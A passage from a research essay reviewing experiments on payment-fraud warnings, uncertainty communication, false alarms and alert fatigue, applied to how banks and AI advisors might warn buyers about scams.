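*Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era* (Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this question. In it, 8,958 British adults completed a task in a mock banking app, where they chose whether to make or cancel three payments. The payments covered an invoice for a new kitchen, a laptop from a seller on Facebook Marketplace and an overdue tax bill. One of the three, chosen at random for each person, was fraudulent and contained clues such as awkward wording or an email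 address that didn't fit the sender.

Participants earned half the value of every legitimate payment they made and lost the full value of every fraudulent one. They also lost money if they cancelled a legitimate payment. The stakes were small, because £1,000 in the game was worth £1 and nobody's final earnings could fall below zero.

These rewards favoured paying. By the earlier formula for the action threshold, participants should have cancelled only if the probability of fraud was above a third, even ignoring the penalty for cancelling a legitimate payment. Open Banking's *Using behavioral insights and experimentation to prevent APP fraud* (2021), a preliminary report on the same experiment, describes a tax bill of £1,345.90 with a possible £5,000 loss for not paying. For that bill, the threshold is about 81%. Yet people who used the standard app made only 57% of the legitimate payments,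 so they were much more cautious than the rewards justified.

The researchers tested three changes to the app, alone and in every combination. The first added buttons for cancelling the payment, saving it for later or calling the bank. The second added messages about how much the person could lose. The third replaced the standard warnings with targeted ones, which appeared mainly when a payment looked risky. About 1,100 people used each version.

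| Version of the app | Made the fraudulent payment | Legitimate payments made |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard warnings | 22% | 57% |
| Standard warnings, loss messages | 18% | 51% |
| Standard warnings, buttons | 10% | 43% |
| Standard warnings, loss messages, buttons | 8% | 37% |
| Targeted warnings | 23% | 65% |
| Targeted warnings, loss messages | 22% | 67% |
| Targeted warnings, buttons | 4% | 50% |
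| Targeted warnings, loss messages, buttons | 6% | 49% |

The buttons made by far the biggest difference. Combined with targeted warnings, they cut the share of people who paid the fraudster from 22% to 4%. Legitimate payments also fell, from 57% to 50%. In the fake laptop sale, which fooled more people than the other two frauds, the share who paid fell from 33% to 5%.

Compared with standard warnings, targeted warnings alone did not significantly reduce fraud, but they raised legitimate payments by 8 percentage points. The standard warnings evidently discouraged some legitimate payments without stopping more scams.

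Loss messages had no effect with the targeted warnings. With the standard warnings they had a small effect, which faded and was no longer significant by the third payment. The buttons kept working through the third payment. With targeted warnings, they cut fraud from 27% to 5% when the fraudulent payment came first, and from 18% to 1% when it came last. But the three payments took only about 20 minutes, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people would respond after a year of seeing the same screen.

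The results for older people are relevant to banks that single them out for extra checks. After adjusting for income and gender, participants aged 65 and over made the fraudulent payment only 3 percentage points less often than those aged 18 to 24, but made the legitimate payments 23 percentage points less often. So they were much more suspicious, but not much better at telling fraudulent payments from legitimate ones.

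### Why a button might do more than a warning

Akesson and colleagues suggest that people who feel uneasy about a payment need a reminder that they can stop and an easy way to do it, rather than more information about fraud. This fits CommBank's finding that many scam victims had suspected something but went ahead anyway.

Open Banking offers a second explanation: the warnings on risky payments were too unconvincing. If people mainly need a way out of the payment, an AI advisor will achieve little by wording its warnings better. If the warnings were just weak, giving a specific reason for suspicion might work as well as offering a button. We can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right, because nobody saw a more convincing warning.

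*Experimental evidence on Educational Tips and Warnings within a Digital Payment App* (Gulesci, 2024) is a registered plan for an Irish trial that would divide 3,000 people into four equal groups. One group would use an ordinary payment app, and the others would see general tips on fraud, tips about the particular type of scam, or a visual warning just before confirming the payment. If the specific tips worked much better than the general ones, that would support the second explanation. The researchers planned to finish by the end of May 2025, but the trial's registry entry lists no results. The plan also had no group with extra buttons, so the trial could not show whether good tips work as well as giving people an easy way out of the payment.

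It is also unclear which of the British buttons had an effect. Calling the bank is an independent check, but someone who presses "cancel" may only be following the app's suggestion.

People can follow such a hint without understanding it. Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues at Google redesigned the warning that the Chrome browser shows when a connection to a website may not be secure. They made the safe choice a prominent button and moved the option to continue to a less visible link. More people turned back, but few understood what the warning was about. That is a success if the only goal is to prevent losses, but it is close to a failure on the first view of advice, because people who don't know what a warning means can't tell when they have good reason to ignore it.

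Where a message appears may also matter. Open Banking describes a second experiment in which people started a payment in one firm's app and approved it in their bank's. When the account-name check appeared in the first app and the scam warning in the second, 26% paid the fraudster, compared with 20% when both appeared in the bank's app. Moving both to the first app made no significant difference. These figures are preliminary, from about half of the planned 3,000 participants.

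The buyer has already chosen the laptop by the time any of these screens appears. Axiom Economics' *Using Behavioural Economics to Understand and Prevent Authorised Push Payments Fraud* (2025) notes that some people are psychologically committed by the payment stage and want to get the payment over with. A chatbot has an advantage over these screens if the buyer asks it about the seller before agreeing to the sale.

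### The cost when scams are rare

One in three payments in the experiment was fraudulent, so the app with targeted warnings and buttons lost fewer than one legitimate payment for every scam it stopped. That looks like an excellent trade-off.

Now suppose only 1 payment in 1,000 is a scam. If every payment got the same treatment, the same app would stop an average of 0.18 scams per 1,000 payments and lose 7% of the 999 legitimate payments, or about 70. That is about 390 legitimate payments lost for each scam stopped.

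Real scams are rarer still. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026) puts fraud of all kinds at about 1 in 10,000 payments, close to the 90 APP scams per million that Frontier Economics found in Britain. The table also shows what would happen if only payments flagged by the earlier imaginary detector got the treatment. A flag from that detector multiplies the odds of a scam by 90.

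| Share of payments that are scams | Legitimate payments lost per scam stopped, treating every payment | Treating only flagged payments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 3 (the experiment) | 0.8 | – |
| 1 in 1,000 | 390 | 4 |
| 1 in 10,000 (Ireland) | 3,900 | 43 |
| 90 in 1,000,000 (Britain) | 4,300 | 48 |

Treating only flagged payments therefore divides the cost per scam stopped by 90. If each scam would take £800, treating every British payment is worthwhile only if a lost payment costs an honest person less than about 19p. Treating only flagged payments raises that limit to about £17. Delaying a payment by a day might well cost less than £17, but losing the cheap laptop for good would cost the buyer £150.

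The true effect on legitimate payments is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Akesson and colleagues call their estimates for legitimate payments upper bounds, because they had told participants at the start that some payments might not be legitimate, which may have made them unusually suspicious. Open Banking adds that some of the legitimate payments may have looked suspicious. Participants were also judging invented stories, while real customers recognise most of their own payments, and few would cancel their rent payment just because an app offered that option. Participants who saved a payment for later also seem to have had no chance to go back and make it.

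The benefit may be too high for similar reasons. People who already expect a fraud need only a way to back out, but a victim who trusts the seller has no reason to look for one. Participants also had no fraudster telling them which button to press, as some of Santander's customers probably did when they changed their answers about having seen the item. The figure of 390 could therefore be too high or too low. But even if the true loss of legitimate payments were a tenth of the measured one, treating every payment would still lose about 39 legitimate payments per scam stopped if 1 in 1,000 payments were scams, and about 430 at the British rate.

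### Probabilities against instructions

Akesson and colleagues did not show anyone a probability. The best direct comparison of probabilities and instructions comes from experiments about icy roads. In LeClerc and Joslyn's *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making* (2011), participants played the manager of a road maintenance company over 120 winter nights. Each night they saw the forecast low temperature and decided whether to salt the roads. Salting cost money, but failing to salt before a freeze brought a much larger penalty. Participants learned the actual temperature straight away, and their pay depended on how well they did.

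Some people saw only the forecast temperature. Others also saw how uncertain it was, a recommendation about whether to salt the roads, or both. Those who saw the uncertainty were better at judging both when to salt and when not to, though their decisions were still some way from the best possible. The recommendation didn't improve decisions, whether people saw it with or without the uncertainty information.

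This is a problem for the second view, that the advisor should do the arithmetic and tell people what to do. A recommendation can help only if people follow it, and a manager who sees a forecast just above freezing may not understand why the advice is to salt. Giving the probability of freezing explains why. Telling people at what point the advice would change, as the advisor did with the laptop buyer, might also explain it, but LeClerc and Joslyn did not test advice worded that way.

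People can ignore instructions even when their lives are at stake. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, cites reports that 40% of residents did not obey orders to evacuate as Hurricane Ike approached the Gulf Coast in 2008, despite a warning of "certain death". One explanation LeClerc considers is that people often risk a larger loss to avoid a certain one. Evacuating is a certain loss, and so is giving up a cheap laptop, so telling a buyer how much they could lose may do little to change their decision. This explanation is weaker for small risks, where people tend to accept the certain loss instead.

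Admitting uncertainty also increased trust in the forecast, unlike in the studies of official statistics. This is probably because LeClerc and Joslyn's participants saw what happened each morning. If the forecast is 34°F and the temperature falls to 31°F, the forecast looks wrong to someone who saw only that figure, but not to someone who knew a freeze was possible. A person who reads one article about unemployment never gets this feedback, and the laptop buyer gets it at most once.

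### When the advice is an accusation

Telling the buyer that a sale is probably a scam means accusing the seller of lying, and people resist such accusations even from an accurate AI. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people judged whether short personal stories about things like car accidents and missed work deadlines were true. Beside each story, they saw a verdict from a supposed lie-detection program on a slider from a confident "lie" to a confident "truth", and they gave their own answer on the same scale. The program was right 89% of the time for half the participants and 54% of the time for the other half.

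When the program called a story a lie, people's answers were on average 19 points closer to "truth" than the program's on the 100-point scale. The program's accusations averaged about 25 points on the "lie" side, so people's answers averaged only about 6 points on that side. When the program called a story true, people's answers were only 5 points closer to "lie" than the program's. People's answers also differed more from the program's when it was more confident, especially when it called a story a lie.

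This pattern could arise even if confidence doesn't put people off. Someone who ignored the program and always answered near the middle would also end up furthest from its most confident verdicts, and a general habit of believing people would make the gap largest for verdicts that someone was lying. It is clearer that overruling the program made people less accurate. Loconte and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen true story would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, where guessing gives 50%. The accurate program scored 90% and the people who used it scored 76%, so they would have done better to copy its answers.

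Part of the reason was overconfidence, since people who thought they were better than the program strayed further from it. But calling someone a liar is also socially awkward, and a laptop buyer may feel this after chatting with a friendly seller. An independent check avoids much of this awkwardness. The buyer can ask to see the laptop without accusing anyone or first accepting that the seller is probably a fraud.

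Whether people asked for the verdict also seems to matter. Loconte and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people who chose to see a lie detector's verdicts were more likely to follow its accusations than people who had to see them. The people who chose to look may have been more suspicious to begin with, but the result suggests that people may be more likely to follow a warning they asked a chatbot for than the same warning in a bank's pop-up.

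### When a cue takes the place of a check

An advisor that explains its uncertainty well may also make people less likely to check its answers for themselves. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 Americans eight hard medical questions with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw the model's uncertainty about either the whole answer, each step of its reasoning, or each word.

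People who saw the uncertainty for each step searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34% in the group without any cues. They also clicked fewer links, though the paper gives inconsistent figures for how many. One participant said they didn't check because the tool seemed "to summarize all key information". Cues about individual words raised agreement with the model from 67% to 73%. None of the three cues made people's answers significantly more accurate.

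The drop in searching is less worrying than it first looks, because the group with step-by-step cues still searched on 34% of the questions that the model had got wrong, the same as the overall rate without cues. They searched on only 16% of those it had got right. They may have been choosing to search when an answer needed checking. If so, the searches didn't help, perhaps because the questions were too hard to settle with a quick search.

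The danger is greater with scams because a fraudster can write the text the model is judging. A chatbot might tell a laptop buyer that it is fairly sure the photos are genuine, less sure about the price and unsure about the seller's account. This could feel like a thorough investigation even though nobody has seen the laptop. If the advisor gives such a breakdown at all, it should say which doubts it cannot resolve and what the buyer could do to resolve them.

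### Warnings to people who have already paid a scammer

The experiments so far used invented cases or small sums. Axiom Economics notes that researchers have done relatively little to test whether such measures work in real life. One of the better real-life studies involves paper mail.

American postal inspectors intercept letters in which people send money to known fraudsters, for example to claim a fake lottery prize. They normally return the envelope with a yellow sticker and no explanation. *The effectiveness of a Fraud Fighter counter-messaging campaign* (Langton and DeLiema, 2025) describes a trial that randomly assigned the senders' households to get one letter about recognising scams, a series of varied mailings, or just the returned envelope. The mailings invited people to become "fraud fighters" who resist scams and report them. The inspectors then watched the mail for four months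 to see who sent money to a scammer again.

*Calling All Fraud Fighters!* (Langton, DeLiema and colleagues, 2026) found that, among 2,253 victims, the campaign cut repeat victimisation by 5 percentage points, or 22%, compared with no intervention. These figures imply that about 23% of households without the campaign paid a mail scammer again, compared with 18% of those that got it, or one fewer repeat victim for every 20 households. The result was statistically significant, but not by a wide margin (p = 0.029). The trial's main strength is that the researchers observed actual payments to fraudsters and did not rely on victims to report them. They could not see whether the same people lost money by phone or online.

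By contrast, *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* (2024) found that a Danish bank's mass message to customers over 40 had no significant effect on fraud in any of the statistical models. The two campaigns differed in content and frequency, but also in who received them. Nearly a quarter of the untreated American households were about to pay another scammer, while very few bank customers are in that position at any given time. A message to all of them can therefore prevent few scams, and any effect is hard to detect.

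Practice may work better than messages. Bird and Mazer (*Building Critical Capabilities*, 2026) tested phone-based fraud training in Uganda. People who had recently been scammed lost less money after the training, and people who hadn't been scammed saved more. Both groups used mobile money more than before, so the training did not protect people by scaring them away from it. The Kenyan tips described earlier made people distrust genuine messages as well as fake ones. Practice may explain the better result in Uganda, though the two studies measured different things.

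### Why the results conflict

Giving people probabilities worked best in LeClerc and Joslyn's road-salting experiments, while the British payment experiment by Akesson and colleagues had the most success with offering people an easier way out. Neither study tested the other's method.

The two tasks also call for different kinds of help. A number is more useful to the road manager, who knows the price of salt and the size of the penalty, faces the same decision 120 times, and soon learns how often a given forecast ends in ice. An easy way to stop or check is probably more useful to the laptop buyer, who decides once, hasn't worked out what they would lose by walking away, and, unlike the manager, depends on facts from someone who may be lying. If the buyer cancels, they may never find out whether the seller was honest. A bank's fraud investigator is closer to the manager, because they handle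 many similar cases and learn how most of them turn out.

Experience can also lead people to discount a stated risk. LeClerc describes evidence that people treat a rare event as less likely when they learn about it from experience than when they read its probability. A buyer who has made 20 trouble-free purchases from strangers may therefore ignore a warning that the next one has an 8 in 100 chance of being a scam, although someone facing that risk each time would have only about a 19% chance of avoiding a scam in 20 purchases.

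Uncertainty information improved decisions about roads but not answers to medical questions, probably because the numbers differed in quality. Forecasters can check their probabilities against thousands of past nights. Villavicencio and colleagues took theirs from a language model, and they note that such models are often overconfident even when wrong. If an advisor shows a low uncertainty rating beside a wrong answer, people who trust the rating will make the wrong choice.

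### A trial that would settle the matter

A bank could answer most of these questions by randomly varying what customers see when it flags a payment. For each customer, it would decide separately whether to show the probability of a scam, a recommendation with a reason, and buttons to postpone the payment or make a suitable check. That gives eight combinations, the same layout that Akesson and colleagues used, and lets the bank use every customer in the trial to measure each element's effect. The group with none of the three would see the bank's usual warning, so nobody would have less protection than now.

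Akesson and colleagues considered a trial in a live app impractical because scams are so rare that the trial might need many millions of payments. Testing only flagged payments would make it much more feasible. If 0.8% of flagged payments are scams, as with the earlier detector on British transfers, a bank that wants an 80% chance of detecting a one-fifth fall in that rate needs about 44,000 flagged payments with each element and 44,000 without it, by the standard formula. If it tested all payments, it would need about 3.9 million with the element and 3.9 million without. A bank that handled a tenth of Britain's Faster Payments and flagged 1% of them would collect enough flagged payments in about a week, but would then have to wait many months for victims to report their losses.

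Because the bank had assigned the screens at random, it could compare the total losses each group later reported without knowing which cancelled payments were scams. More than 99% of the flagged payments would be legitimate, so legitimate payments would account for nearly all of any difference in how many were completed. The bank should count completed payments again after a month to separate buyers who only waited a day from those who gave up. It should also ask a sample of customers what they had learned from the screen and whether they made a check. Otherwise it couldn't distinguish a button that works only because people obey it from one that helps them decide.

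## Do false alarms teach people to ignore warnings?

If more than 99 of every 100 flagged payments are legitimate, nearly everyone who sees a warning and pays anyway will find that nothing goes wrong. Banks and AI developers have reason to fear that these people will then ignore a later warning that is correct.

Three processes could lead people to ignore warnings, and people often call all three "alert fatigue". In the cry-wolf effect, people respond less because earlier warnings proved false. A buyer who pays despite a warning and receives the laptop will probably believe the next warning less. In habituation, people respond less because they have seen a warning many times, whether or not it was right. The buyer may still trust the bank but press "Continue" without reading. People can also read a warning, believe it and decide that acting on it isn't worth the time.

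| Process | What has changed | What should help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cry-wolf effect | The person believes the warning less | A better record, or a warning that admits its uncertainty |
| Habituation | The person notices the warning less | Rarer warnings, or a new appearance |
| Reasoned decision | The person thinks heeding it costs too much | A quicker check, or warnings only where more is at stake |

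A remedy may do nothing if it doesn't address why people ignore a warning. Making the warning brighter won't restore the trust of someone who has seen it fail. If people have stopped reading the warnings, a more accurate detector won't help them.

### How false alarms wear down belief

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz ran the best-known early experiments and described them in his book *Cry Wolf* (1984). He told volunteers to expect an electric shock and then cancelled it. When he made the threat again, they showed weaker physical signs of fear. This was evidence that a false alarm makes the next threat less frightening, but people who are less frightened may still act on a warning.

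Joachim Meyer later separated two ways people act on an alarm system, compliance and reliance. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, defines compliance as the tendency to do what an alert suggests, and reliance as the tendency to hold back as long as there is no alert. For example, a buyer complies when they stop a payment because the app flagged it, and relies on the app when they skip the viewing because it showed no flag.

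In Meyer's analysis, compliance should depend only on how often flags are right, and reliance only on how often unflagged cases are safe. With the earlier imaginary detector, about one in 110,000 unflagged British transfers would be a scam, so people needn't worry about an unflagged rent payment. But if a tenth of cheap laptop sales were scams, about one in 90 unflagged sales (1.1%) would be a scam. That is above the 0.7% at which a £5 check becomes worthwhile, so the laptop buyer should check even without a flag.

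People do not keep the two responses so separate. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students follow a moving target with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge for faults. A quarter of the students had no alarm and a quarter had a perfect one. Another group's alarm caught all 40 faults but sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a fault. The last group's alarm gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 faults.

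The students with frequent false alarms still responded to 93% of genuine alarms, compared with 96% for students with the perfect alarm. But they were worse at telling faults from normal readings than students who had no alarm. They also followed the target less accurately than the perfect-alarm group while the alarm was silent, apparently because they kept checking the gauge even though their alarm never missed a fault. False alarms therefore damaged reliance as well as compliance, whereas misses seemed to damage only reliance.

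Each group had only eight students, and they could check the gauge themselves, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often a laptop buyer would obey a flag. But it suggests that a bank can't judge the harm from false alarms just by counting ignored warnings, because some customers may keep obeying the flags but worry more about payments that weren't flagged.

### Better odds or fewer false alarms

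Roulston and Smith argued that forecasters should warn less often if false alarms reduce compliance. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) was the first controlled test of that argument, and it again used an icy-road scenario. In their earlier experiment, LeClerc reports, people followed the advice to salt the roads for an average of only three nights before abandoning it. Almost 60% of that advice had been false alarms.

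The new experiment ran for 60 winter nights. Salting cost $1,000, and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000, so the best policy was to salt whenever the chance of freezing reached 20%. The researchers varied how high that chance had to be before the program advised salting, and showed some people the forecast chance of freezing. The table gives LeClerc's results for the 354 people in the analysis, with costs calculated from each night's forecast risk.

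| Program advised salting at | Advice that was a false alarm | Average cost, advice only | Average cost, advice and probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 68% | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 64% | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 60% | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 53% | $1,042 | $997 |

People given no advice also averaged $1,084, so the advice with the most false alarms saved no money on average when given on its own. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to costs, trust or compliance. Showing the probability alongside the advice at the 20% threshold saved $59 a night and made people follow the advice more often.

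This supports stating the probability alongside a recommendation. But the share of false alarms ranged only from 53% to 68%, far below the 99% or more that a bank might produce. Cutting that share from 99% to 60% could have a much larger effect than cutting it from 64% to 60%.

*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) helps to explain why the probability matters. In each of 100 rounds, participants could pay to protect themselves against a loss of 100 tokens, which had a 50% chance on average. Protection cost half of the participants 75 tokens, so without a forecast it made sense for them to take the risk. The laptop buyer is in a similar position, because they have already decided to pay for the laptop unless something changes their mind.

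When the forecast meant that these people should buy protection, those who saw only the probability did so 88% of the time, compared with 62% for those who saw only a recommendation. When it meant that they should take the risk as usual, those who saw only the recommendation did so 86% of the time, compared with 81% for those who saw only the probability. People who saw both made the right choice 82% and 83% of the time, nearly as often as the better group in each case.

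In Bolton and Katok's statistical model, each earlier wrong forecast cut the odds of following advice to change course by about 9% if people saw only a recommendation, and by about 5% if they saw a probability. As with the icy roads, a forecast that includes its uncertainty probably looks less wrong afterwards. But their count of wrong forecasts includes losses that nobody predicted, so the figures don't measure the effect of false alarms alone.

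### Tornado warnings

About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, and researchers disagree about whether these lead to more deaths. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009), which covers tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, provides the strongest evidence that they do. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false, other things being equal. A typical difference between areas in that share (one standard deviation) was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more expected injuries.

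Simmons and Sutter measured casualties and did not observe how people responded to warnings. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed people within a month of severe weather. People in counties with a higher share of false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action. The results imply about 18% lower odds for each extra 10 percentage points in that share.

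Yet these people had little idea how common false alarms were. Nearly 65% rated their frequency as 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 to 10, although most of their counties had false-alarm rates above 50%. The actual rate did not predict people's ratings once the researchers allowed for other factors, and the ratings did not predict who took shelter. If false alarms did change behaviour, it was probably not because people had worked out that most warnings were wrong. People may have stopped noticing the warnings, or the counties may have differed in some way that the researchers did not measure.

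In four surveys of more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019, *Cry Wolf Effect?*) found that neither the actual share of false alarms nor the number of warnings predicted who had acted. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had acted. In one pair of surveys, respondents put the local share of false alarms at 39% on average, when it was about 87%.

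These surveys are weaker evidence than the casualty figures because they rely on people's memories of what they did. They were also unlikely to detect an effect, since false alarms were very common almost everywhere and about 30% of participants lived in counties where every warning had been false. After a false alarm, 58% expected to listen more to the next warning, but 55% said they would look for more information before deciding whether to act.

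A false alarm that makes people check later warnings before obeying them does much less harm when there is time to check. Looking for more information may be the right response for the laptop buyer, but during a tornado warning it can waste the few minutes available for taking shelter.

### How repetition wears down attention

In a video study that Christopher Bonafide and colleagues published in 2015, nurses at a children's hospital took longer to respond to monitor alarms when they had heard more needless ones over the previous two hours. On an ordinary ward, 99% of the alarms needed no action.

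The delay could come from habituation, disbelief or a sensible decision to finish something more urgent first. The US Food and Drug Administration recorded 566 deaths linked to monitor alarms between 2005 and 2008, but counts from accident reports also cannot show why staff failed to respond.

Brain scans can isolate habituation better because they record people's responses before they decide whether to obey. In a 2018 study, Anthony Vance and colleagues scanned people's brains and tracked their eyes while they looked at computer security warnings over five days. The responses weakened with repetition and recovered only partly between days. In a separate three-week field experiment, the team warned people about the permissions requested by apps they were installing on their phones. People heeded a standard warning less and less, while a warning that kept changing its appearance lost much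 less of its effect.

Even so, computer users do not ignore every warning. In 2013, Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt reported on more than 25 million warnings in the Chrome and Firefox browsers. People clicked past fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malicious software and fake websites, but about 70% of Chrome's warnings about security certificates, which are used to verify a website's identity. Certificate warnings were notorious for false alarms, so people may have learned which warnings deserved their attention. The warnings also differed in design, so false alarms may not explain the whole gap.

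### When ignoring a warning is reasonable

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argues that people are often rational to reject security advice. Few people become victims in any one year, but everyone has to spend time following the advice. Suppose an attack affects 1% of users a year and each victim spends 10 hours clearing it up. The average user loses six minutes a year to the attack. Even advice that prevented it completely would waste time overall if following it took the average user more than about one second a day.

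The same reasoning gives the time that honest customers spend on false alarms for each scam prevented. If each warning takes *t* seconds, a share *v* of flags are right and the warning stops a share *d* of the scams it flags, this time is

*t*(1 − *v*) / (*dv*).

The table is based on three assumptions: each warning takes 30 seconds, warnings stop one in ten flagged scams, and time is worth £12 an hour. At that rate, a 30-second pause costs 10p.

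| Payments that get a warning | Share that are scams | Time spent on false alarms per scam prevented | Value of that time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every Faster Payment | 0.009% | 926 hours | £11,110 |
| Those the imaginary detector flags | 0.8% | 10 hours | £123 |
| Those a better detector flags | 8% | 56 minutes | £11 |
| Those an excellent detector flags | 50% | 5 minutes | £1 |

If a prevented scam saves £671, the average loss in a British purchase scam, the imaginary detector's warnings are worth the time even though more than 99% are wrong. They would not be worth it only if they stopped fewer than about one in 54 of the scams they flagged. Warning about every payment would not be worthwhile, because it would take £1,111 worth of honest customers' time per scam even if it stopped every scam.

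Customers may still have good reason to ignore warnings that benefit society, because they spend time reading them while their bank gets much of the saving. UK Finance's figures imply that purchase scams cost about £2.15 per British adult in 2025, or 47p after refunds. A customer who valued their time at £12 an hour and cared only about that 47p should spend less than two and a half minutes a year on warnings. That is enough to read four 30-second warnings, even if they prevented every loss.

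Herley's argument is strongest against advice that everyone must follow all the time, such as inspecting every web address. It also relies on American banks having covered almost all losses from unauthorised transfers. But victims who send the money themselves often get nothing back, and someone about to transfer £20,000 to a stranger has much more at stake than the average customer. An advisor that can identify such cases has a good answer to Herley, because it can reserve a five-minute check for the few payments that warrant one.

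### Fewer and better-targeted warnings

Axiom Economics recommends showing warnings on risky payments but not on routine ones. It suspects that customers otherwise grow tired of warnings or dismiss them by "muscle memory". The effect of the loss messages faded in the short British payment experiment, which fits this suspicion.

Reducing the number of false alarms is the only remedy that addresses all three processes, but a bank can usually do it only by missing more scams. Suppose the bank makes the imaginary detector stricter, so that in a million British transfers it catches 63 scams instead of 81 but flags 1,000 legitimate payments instead of 9,999. About 6% of flags are then right, up from 0.8%. The stricter detector prevents more scams only if customers become at least 29% more likely to heed a flag, for example, if the share who heed one rises from 20% to 26%.

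Nobody has measured whether customers would respond that strongly. For tornadoes, Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and shorter notice did about equal harm, and concluded that forecasters couldn't save lives by trading one kind of error for the other. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that forecasters have since raised their threshold for warnings anyway, without becoming more skilful. But a bank that can get extra data of the kind tested in the Open Banking pilot can reduce both kinds of error at once.

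### Graded alarms

A graded alarm shows how likely the danger is. In 1988, Robert Sorkin and two colleagues tested a "likelihood alarm display". Volunteers followed a target while monitoring a set of numbers, and an alarm told them by colour or synthetic speech how likely it was that the numbers contained a signal. The volunteers used this information in their decisions, and the display helped them divide their attention between the tasks without necessarily requiring more attention overall.

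Grading alerts by risk should reduce the cry-wolf effect because a mild alert is a weaker claim. If a bank tells a customer buying a laptop that "about 1 in 100 payments like this is a scam" and the laptop arrives, the bank was not wrong. The results from LeClerc and Joslyn and from Bolton and Katok fit this explanation, since people in both cases responded better when they could see the probability behind the advice.

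A bank could show a line of text when a payment carries a 1% risk, ask the buyer to make a check at 8%, and hold the payment at 50%. It would still need to limit the mild alerts, or customers could get used to them and stop reading the stronger ones too. These thresholds should also depend on the amount at stake.

### Changing how warnings look

Varying a warning's appearance reduces habituation, as the phone experiment showed, but it cannot make the warning more believable or worthwhile. If nearly all the warnings are false, varying their appearance may just make people spend more time on false alarms.

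Varying how a warning looks is riskier for scams than for app permissions, because customers need to recognise a genuine message from their bank. If the bank's warnings look different every week, a fraudster can more easily pass off a fake one. It is safer to keep the bank's name, colours and layout the same and change the content, starting with the fact that makes this payment unusual. For example, "This account opened nine days ago" gives the buyer new information and a reason to believe the warning.

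### Explaining a false alarm afterwards

People seem to tolerate false alarms better when they can see what caused them. LeClerc cites a study of driver warning systems that found this. Many people interviewed by Trainor and colleagues distinguished warnings that were justified at the time from mistakes. But this distinction did not predict who took protective action, so it is unclear whether a good explanation would change what people do.

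Explaining how recommendations are calculated in general is probably not enough. Bolton and Katok told some participants exactly how they calculated each recommendation and found little evidence that this could replace showing the probability. They did not try explaining individual errors. That might work better because it gives people a reason to think the next warning will be different.

Such explanations could matter more for scams than for tornadoes. A buyer who ignores a warning and receives the laptop knows the warning was a false alarm, but a buyer who cancels rarely finds out that the warning was right.

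A bank could correct this by following up both kinds of case. Two weeks after flagging a payment, it might write: "We questioned this payment because the account was new. Did your laptop arrive?" If the buyer had cancelled and other customers later reported the seller, the bank could tell the buyer that the warning was right. The replies would also help the bank improve its detector. Because fraudsters would copy these messages, the bank should send them inside the app and never use them to ask for a password or payment.

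### Does it help that the person asked?

A chatbot the buyer chose to consult has several advantages over a bank's pop-up. The buyer has already decided the question is worth some time, which answers much of Herley's objection. A larger share of its warnings should be right, since people tend to ask about deals that already worry them. The reply also concerns the buyer's own deal, so it should be harder to ignore than a screen that looks the same every time.

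A chatbot can still lose people's trust. Suppose one question in ten concerns a real scam, and a cautious chatbot flags 90% of the scams and half of the honest deals. Then only one warning in six is right, and a regular user will probably notice. If the chatbot also adds "always beware of scams" to every answer, users may come to ignore that too.

The damage from false alarms would be harder to detect with a chatbot than at a bank, because a bank can count the customers who dismiss its warnings, while people who lose faith in a chatbot can just stop asking. Missed scams may also do more harm, because someone who asks a chatbot about a seller and hears that the deal looks fine has more reason to relax than someone whose banking app showed no warning.

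To find out whether chatbots avoid this problem, a developer would have to follow the same users for months and ask them how each deal turned out. The developer could then check whether users became less likely to follow the next warning, or to ask for advice at all, after a false alarm. Simply comparing users who had received false alarms with those who hadn't could mislead, because people who mostly deal with honest sellers will receive more false alarms and may also be less cautious.

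A randomised trial would avoid this. When the risk is close to the point at which a check becomes worthwhile, about 0.7% for the laptop buyer, advising a check and advising payment leave the user about equally well off on average. The chatbot could choose between them at random, so that one group received more false alarms than the other. If that group later made fewer checks on high-risk deals, or asked fewer questions, the false alarms would be the cause. The developer could also separate habituation from lost belief by giving half of each group the same wording every time and the other half new wording. The developer would have to count the users who never came back, since those who keep asking probably still trust the answers.

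## Do AI assistants turn what they know into sound advice?

To give sound advice, an AI advisor has to estimate the risk, choose an action that fits the risk and the stakes, and word the advice so that the user understands it correctly. It can go wrong at any of these steps. In the laptop sale, it could put the risk at 1% when it is 8%. It could get the 8% right but tell the buyer to pay without checking. Or it could recommend a check but add that the seller is "probably fine", so the buyer doesn't bother.

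### Estimating the risk

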